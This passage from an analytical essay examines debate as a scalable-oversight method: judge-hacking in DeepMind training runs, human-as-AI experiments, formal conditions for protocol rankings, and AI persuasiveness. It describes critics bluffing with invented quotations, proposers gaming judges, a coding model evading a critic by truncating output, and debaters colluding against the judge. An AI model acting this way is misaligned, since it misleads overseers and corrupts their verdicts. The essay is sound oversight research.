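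Nobody has measured the first half of that comparison, and Kenton and colleagues give no figures for how well the judge did with untrained critics at different lengths. They also publish no training curves for the unlimited runs and don't say whether accuracy ended up below that of judge-only training, where it was also falling. The reversal is plausible but unproven, though the collapse is good evidence that this form of debate fails under training.

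The judge's bias towards long answers helps explain the collapse. The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Once the critic wins almost every time, the proposer has little to learn from.

A word limit removes only one way of fooling the judge. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against the proposer. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

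The word limit may also stop the critic from explaining real mistakes. The successful critique that Arcadia Alignment published from the best-of-N experiments is about 300 words long, twice the highest limit here, although its counterexample takes up only the last few sentences. An error in a long program or a research report could easily take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers found no loss of accuracy at 50 words, but they tested contest mathematics, where a single false step is often enough to invalidate a solution.

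Choosing a word limit would be harder without an answer key. A developer could see that something was wrong if the critic won nearly every debate against a model known to be fairly competent, but it would be much harder to tell whether a limit of 150 words allowed useful explanations or more effective bluffs.

### When the judge is weaker

When the judge had to reply briefly without reasoning first, and so could rarely solve the problems itself, more turns clearly helped. The judge's MCC was most stable in debate with a rebuttal, less stable in debate with only a critique, and least stable in judge-only training. Proposer accuracy followed the same order.

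The transcripts suggest why the rebuttal helped. Without it, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the weakened judge often believed the critic. The rebuttal let the proposer answer. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming any mistake in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

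In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. A critique alone kept that judge's verdicts stable, so the rebuttal had little left to improve. The ranking changed because of the judge, not optimization pressure, so this isn't a rank reversal. But it could still mislead a developer who tested rebuttals with a capable judge, dropped them to save money, and later used the same protocol to train models far beyond the judge's ability.

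Several earlier experiments found that extra turns made no difference to judges. Most of their debaters had little or no training, so their critics may not have learned the bluffs that a rebuttal helps answer. If that is the reason, comparisons of protocols with untrained debaters will tend to undervalue rules that protect the judge from skilled dishonesty.

The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same proposer accuracy as the ordinary judge with only a critique. Its MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast verdicts get worse may matter more than their initial quality. Experiments with untrained debaters can measure only the initial quality.

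### Pairwise comparison and numbered steps

The researchers also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave the whole reward to the one it preferred. Seeing a correct solution was meant to make the mistakes in a wrong one easier to spot. But the proposer learned to hack this judge faster than in ordinary judge-only training, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

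Part of the trouble may be that in many pairs, neither solution is more correct than the other. If a model is right 70% of the time overall, its two solutions to the same problem are both right or both wrong in at least 58% of pairs. The judge still has to choose one, and it may reward style or confidence. This preliminary test held back no problems, so it shows how quickly the judge was hacked but not how well the model would do on new problems.

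In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary judge-only training and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

Both ideas sound sensible and might do well in a test with untrained models. The researchers don't report such a test, so these failures don't establish that training reversed a ranking. They do show that a protocol can have a plausible argument behind it and still fail in training.

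### Does the critic need training?

Debate would take less compute and be easier to control if a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one. Training can't make a fixed critic better at bluffing.

Experiments disagree about whether a frozen critic helps and whether improving the critic helps further. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics gave no benefit over judge-only training. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, an ordinary prompted critic often helped, but selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing.

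The amount of optimization pressure may explain much of the conflict. A proposer has much less opportunity to find the gaps in a fixed critic in twenty attempts at a problem than in a long training run. *RLAC* (2025) trains a model to write code against a critic that looks for failures. When the critic was fixed, the tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the model learned to avoid detection by simplifying or cutting its output instead of fixing the bugs. It solved 92.1% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.3% when the critic was trained too.

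That difference is small, and *RLAC* used an external validator, which debate usually lacks, to check whether each alleged failure was real. The critic therefore couldn't win by sounding confident. Training a critic is safer when something reliable checks its claims. If a weak judge checks them, training may make the critic better at bluffing as well as at finding errors.

The critics' instructions may also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, while the default critic prompt in the Google DeepMind runs included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. If the frozen critics had a prompt similar to that default, they would have gone on conceding and might have missed many errors. The published account doesn't specify the frozen critics' prompt or model.

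Another possible reason is that much of the critic's benefit in the best-of-N experiments seems to come from averaging over 50 critiques, whereas each debate in training has only one critique.

The choice of judge could also affect the result. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate with untrained debaters improves on an adviser without a critic only when the judge is capable enough. Flash Lite might have been too weak to use an untrained critic's arguments on these problems, and training might have taught the critic to write arguments that Flash Lite could use.

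Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some support to this idea. They trained a critic with access to the true answers and kept the proposer fixed. The critic learned to tell whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could recognise mistakes, but this judge was hard to convince, perhaps because its verdicts were too noisy or because it tended to stick to its first verdict.

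Training the critic could also help the proposer directly. Both roles share one set of weights in the Google DeepMind runs, so practice at finding mistakes might carry over to writing solutions. Kenton and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that training in one role may interfere with training in the other.

The difference in pressure seems the most likely explanation, and if so, both groups could be right. A fixed critic might be enough at first but fail once the proposer learns to get past it. The choice between a fixed and a trained critic would then depend on how long training lasts. Testing this would require long runs with both kinds of critic, using the same judge, problems and instructions. So far, one group's evidence comes from 28 questions and the other's from preliminary runs without published curves.

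### How far the result might carry over

All of these runs used mathematics problems with a single final answer. On such problems, a judge can often check an argument that a step is wrong. The tasks where developers most need debate, such as judging a long report or weighing competing values, may leave more room for persuasive but wrong arguments.

Mathematics may also have made debate harder in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic had exposed a real mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. This removes some of debate's intended advantage, since pointing to one bad step no longer settles whether the answer is correct.

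The judge and the debaters also had similar designs and training data, and the best debate run was only about eight percentage points more accurate than the judge working alone. This setup is much closer to a developer using one generation of models to train the next than to people supervising a system far beyond their own abilities.

Outside researchers can't repeat the runs exactly, because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. A similar experiment with open models would be valuable, especially if it used the same learning rate for judge-only training and debate.

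In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. They would accept a critic that lies if the proposer's answers were correct, because they plan to use only those answers after training. But as in the July runs, one model learned both roles. The experiments measured whether its final answers were correct, but not whether it had become less honest in other situations.

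Debate also depends on the two players competing. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model is inclined to do this.

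## What experiments with people can show about rankings

Few researchers can train debaters on the scale of the Google DeepMind runs, but many can recruit people to debate. In a human-as-AI experiment, such as OpenAI's 2019 debates, people play the advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019).

### Why replace models with people

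At the time, debates in ordinary language were far beyond what AI systems could do. Irving and Askell didn't want to wait, because some problems might appear only when people discuss realistic questions that involve values. If people played both debaters, the test would become a social science experiment that needed no machine learning. This is similar to the Wizard of Oz method in human-computer interaction research, in which a person secretly plays the machine, except that here the participants would know the debaters were people.

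They were mainly interested in the judge. They thought a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out would reach answers through debate that they couldn't have reached alone, while a judge who clings to a bias would reward debaters for exploiting it. They guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they didn't know whether people were above it. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the superforecasters who predict world events better than many professionals.

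Irving and Askell also expected comparisons between protocols to hold up better than absolute scores. Judges might find the truth 90% of the time under one set of rules in an experiment and do much worse with advanced AI. But a finding that one set of rules is reliably better than another "may be more likely to generalize into the future". They give no argument for this assumption, which a rank reversal would violate.

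They were more cautious about positive results in general. They worried most that an experiment would make a method that doesn't work look successful. Because they believed that alignment gets harder as AI systems improve, they thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success.

### Practised liars and human tells

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. If an experimenter picks debaters at random, honesty may win only because none of them has learned to lie well. They suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most often, but conceded that a better strategy might still exist. Practice is also expensive, since a new task may require new debaters or more training for the old ones.

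Human weaknesses can help the honest side in ways that wouldn't apply to an AI system. Experts may be bad at lying about their subject because they have spent their careers trying to tell the truth about it. Liars also give themselves away by their tone of voice, their eyes, or taking longer to answer. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these signs.

For example, the honest player won most of the informal games about a hidden picture of a cat or a dog, but Irving and Askell noticed that the judge could ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can describe what they see, while a human liar has trouble inventing details that quickly. A protocol with this rule would probably do very well in an experiment with people, but it would probably do little against a language model, which can invent a whole picture in seconds.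 An experimenter who ranked protocols by how well they worked on people would therefore choose a rule that depends on a human weakness.

Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson in the room believed the liar, because the honest debater didn't notice a misunderstanding about the question. In the next, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. They concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. Two debates on different questions can't rank the two structures, but they show how easily a small change of rules can affect the verdict.

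### What people can still test

After the OpenAI debates, Barnes and Christiano distinguished what a model knows by reasoning step by step from what it knows by generalizing from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge, but obfuscated arguments limit how much of it debate can check. They thought researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for grounds to trust what models learn from data. They wrote that the second approach was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research" than through experiments with people.

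This conclusion applies only to questions about how neural networks generalize, where people can't stand in for a network. Experiments with people can still help with the other approach, for example by showing in which subjects an expert reliably finds an error that another expert has planted.

In 2025, Irving still wanted more experiments with people. In a comment on the obfuscated-arguments problem, he wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hoped for new datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. He also said that Barnes's experiments had a high standard for success, which some of the later ones lacked.

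A rough calculation shows how much the choice of questions affects the number of debates an experiment needs. Suppose judges are wrong in 15% of ordinary debates and 50% of debates with an obfuscated argument, and one debate in twenty contains such an argument. The overall error rate is then 16.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual significance threshold, an experimenter would need about 6,800 debates in which obfuscation can occur and another 6,800 in which it can't. For comparison, Michael and colleagues had 154 debates between people. If the questions were chosen so that every debate in the first group contained an obfuscated argument, about 30 debates in each group would be enough.

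Reading the transcripts could reveal the problem sooner, provided the readers can tell an obfuscated argument from a complicated honest one. But running thousands of debates may make the problem less likely to appear, because each debate would have to be short and cheap, which leaves little room for an elaborate false argument.

Irving has also divided the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether people would reach a safe answer, even with small errors along the way, if they judged every possible line of argument instead of the single line that a debate follows. The second is whether training debaters leads to something close to that answer. Systematic human bias could make the process of judging every line unsafe before training begins. Irving gives the example that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. This bias matters because many organisations plan to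 use scalable oversight for automated safety research.

Experiments with people are essential for answering the question about human judgment. Rank reversals mostly concern the question about training, which is much harder to study with people in place of models.

### What a win or a loss proves

Let e_P(s, h) be the chance that the judge errs under protocol P when the dishonest debater uses strategy s and the honest debater uses strategy h. The dishonest debater chooses from a set S of strategies they are able to find, and the honest debater chooses from a set H. If the dishonest debater picks the most damaging strategy and the honest debater finds the best reply to it, the error rate is

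E_P = max over s in S of (min over h in H of e_P(s, h))

Adding strategies to S can raise this number but never lower it. An experiment with weak liars covers only a small part of S, so if honest play stays the same, the error rate it finds is a minimum for what stronger liars could achieve. A judge who is right in 95% of debates against amateurs could be right in 95%, 60% or 10% against experts.

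An experimenter learns more when the honest side loses than when it wins. A loss proves that a successful dishonest strategy exists, and a more capable debater could presumably use it too. But a better honest debater might repair the failure, because adding strategies to H can lower the error rate. Suppose two dishonest strategies each fool the judge 40% of the time. One relies on the honest debater overlooking a sentence in a long story, and a more careful debater who finds the sentence cuts the error rate to 5%. The other is an obfuscated argument, and the error rate stays at 40% if greater skill doesn't help the honest debater find the flaw.

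AI debaters may also have a defence that people lack. Irving expects that a debater shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar opponent that can read its thoughts or context. Nobody can read a human opponent's mind, so a lie that works between people might fail between two copies of one model. This defence wouldn't directly reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either. Obfuscation therefore seems more likely to carry over to AI debaters than most of the other failures that OpenAI's team found.

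Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a tactic may fool a human judge but not a model, or a model but not a human, so the judge also has to stay the same.

### When a ranking carries over

If every dishonest strategy works at least as well under protocol B as under protocol A, with honest play held fixed, then A's error rate never exceeds B's, however skilled the dishonest debaters become.

The proof is short. With honest play fixed, write e_A(s) and e_B(s) for the two error rates. The assumption is that e_A(s) ≤ e_B(s) for every strategy s. Take any set of strategies that the debaters can find, and let s* be the one that does the most damage under A. Then

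E_A = e_A(s*) ≤ e_B(s*) ≤ E_B

The first inequality is the assumption applied to s*. The second holds because the most damaging strategy under B does at least as much damage under B as s* does. The argument does not depend on the size of the set, so it applies to both amateurs and superhuman debaters. If the assumption also holds against every honest strategy, the argument still holds if the honest side improves too, as long as that side has the same strategies available under both protocols.

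The condition is hard to establish, even for a rule that seems harmless. Suppose two protocols differ only in whether software marks genuine quotations. The marks expose invented quotations, but a liar can also quote a real sentence out of context, and the judge may trust that sentence more because it is marked. That strategy could work better with the marks than without them, so the condition fails.

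The proof also assumes that debaters find the same strategies under both protocols. Suppose a simple lie fools the judge 10% of the time under A and 15% under B, and a sophisticated lie does so 30% of the time under A and 35% under B. A is safer against both. But if debaters learn the sophisticated lie under A and only the simple one under B, the error rates are 30% and 15%, and A looks worse. This could happen if A gives debaters a clearer training signal. A strategy under one protocol may also have no exact equivalent under the other, as with a lie that depends on where a recursive debate goes next, which can't be reproduced exactly in free text.

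Testing strategies one at a time doesn't solve the problem. There might be 100 strategies, for example, of which 99 fool the judge 5% of the time under protocol A and 20% under protocol B. The last one fools the judge 90% of the time under A and 20% under B. The average error rate is then about 6% under A and 20% under B. An experimenter who tests 30 strategies chosen at random will miss the exception 70% of the time and conclude that A is better. A trained debater is much more likely to find the exception, because training rewards whatever wins.

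Each test also requires many debates. Distinguishing an error rate of 15% from one of 20% takes about 900 under each protocol, so testing 30 strategies under two protocols would take about 54,000.

Comparing the rules of two protocols can sometimes replace some of this testing. For example, consultancy removes the opponent from debate, but a liar can still use most of the same tricks.

Even a ranking that carries over is useful only if the better protocol is good enough. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, transcribed in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, knowing which of two protocols fails less often is much less useful.

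### Whether people can apply enough pressure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the persuasive skills of people and AI systems, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

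| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
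| AI systems | – | A prompt telling them to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000, and the next three won smaller prizes. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

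Coaching let the returning debaters practise against the AI, see its prompt, check how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on the other person's views grew by only one point, which could be chance (p = 0.20).

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The coached debaters reached this tie in fewer turns, averaging 4.7 against 6.4 for the slowed AI.

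These conversations were not debates, because they had no opponent and no judge's verdict. The policy questions also had no correct answer, so someone whose agreement rose from 40 to 55 had not necessarily made a mistake. The results measure how persuasive people and AI systems are, but do not directly measure judge accuracy or show which protocol is best.

The tie is still encouraging for human-as-AI experiments because many debate protocols limit the length of each turn. With about 50 words per turn, an expert may be a reasonable substitute for a prompted model, but perhaps not for a trained one. Nobody had trained these AI systems on the participants' responses, and the delay only held back their messages, whereas a debater could use that time to reason privately.

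People are poor substitutes for AI debaters when the rules allow long turns, because people write slowly. At the elite debaters' pace, a 300-word critique would take almost nine minutes to write. An experiment that compared critiques with and without a word limit in live debates between people might find little difference, because the debaters wouldn't write much more without one. In the Google DeepMind runs, however, critics without a limit won almost every debate.

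The number of claims raises a similar problem. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each type of persuader was, while accuracy mattered much less. Participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of their partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The effect on a debate depends on the rules. If one exposed flaw loses the debate, every extra false claim gives the opponent another flaw to expose. If the judge weighs the two cases as a whole, making many false claims may help the dishonest debater, especially when the opponent has room to answer only a few. Experiments with slow human debaters could make these two rules look equally good even if one would work much worse with fast AI debaters.

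### Getting more pressure out of an experiment

Experimenters can get closer to the worst case by offering a bounty that pays only for dishonest wins, which encourages people to look for the most damaging strategy. To compare two protocols, they could offer the same bounty for breaking each one and record how much effort it takes. If one skilled attacker in twenty would find a particular exploit, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attackers working independently will find it. Recruiting more people won't help if the exploit is beyond any human debater. Prizes and bonuses did not bring Hackenburg and colleagues' experts level with the AI, so larger bounties probably can't fully replace training debaters to win.

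Experimenters can also give the dishonest side an advantage, as OpenAI's team did when it let the dishonest debater choose where to recurse. A loss by the honest debater is then harder to interpret, because the advantage may have caused it.

In a comparison between two protocols, the advantage given to the dishonest side should also help it equally under both. Choosing where to recurse is useless in a free-text debate, which has no branches, so giving the dishonest side that choice could change the ranking by itself. Extra time, a partner, or access to the judge's earlier verdicts would be fairer, although these could also help more under one protocol than the other.

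Testing at several levels of pressure shows whether one protocol's lead over another grows or shrinks as pressure rises. Hackenburg and colleagues' groups show that recruitment, selection and coaching can produce a wide range of human skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protocol A is ten points more accurate than B when random crowd workers argue and four points more accurate when coached debaters do. A wins at both levels, but its lead falls by six points as the persuaders' effect rises from 4.7 to 9.7. If that trend continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear at an effect of about 13, roughly the level of the unrestricted AI.

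The trend might not continue, and persuading strangers about policy may be a poor measure of skill at winning debates. Even so, a shrinking lead would be a good reason to test the protocols with trained models before relying on the ranking.

The original reason for using human debaters has also become weaker, since AI systems can now debate in ordinary language, but the reason for using human judges is as strong as it was. Irving and Askell wrote that humans will not change even if the algorithms do, and they expected experiments with people to narrow the choice of methods until machines were ready to test the rest.

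Training AI debaters directly on human verdicts would be expensive. A run like those by Wells and colleagues, with 512 debates per step for 100 steps, would need 51,200 verdicts. If each verdict took ten minutes, the limit OpenAI set for its judges, people would spend about 8,500 hours judging. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, this would cost roughly £100,000.

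A cheaper design would train debaters against a model judge under each protocol, then have people judge debates from several points in training. This would show whether the ranking changes for human judges as the debaters improve. However, the debaters would have learned to exploit the model's weaknesses, so people might look more reliable than they would if the debaters had been trained against human judges.
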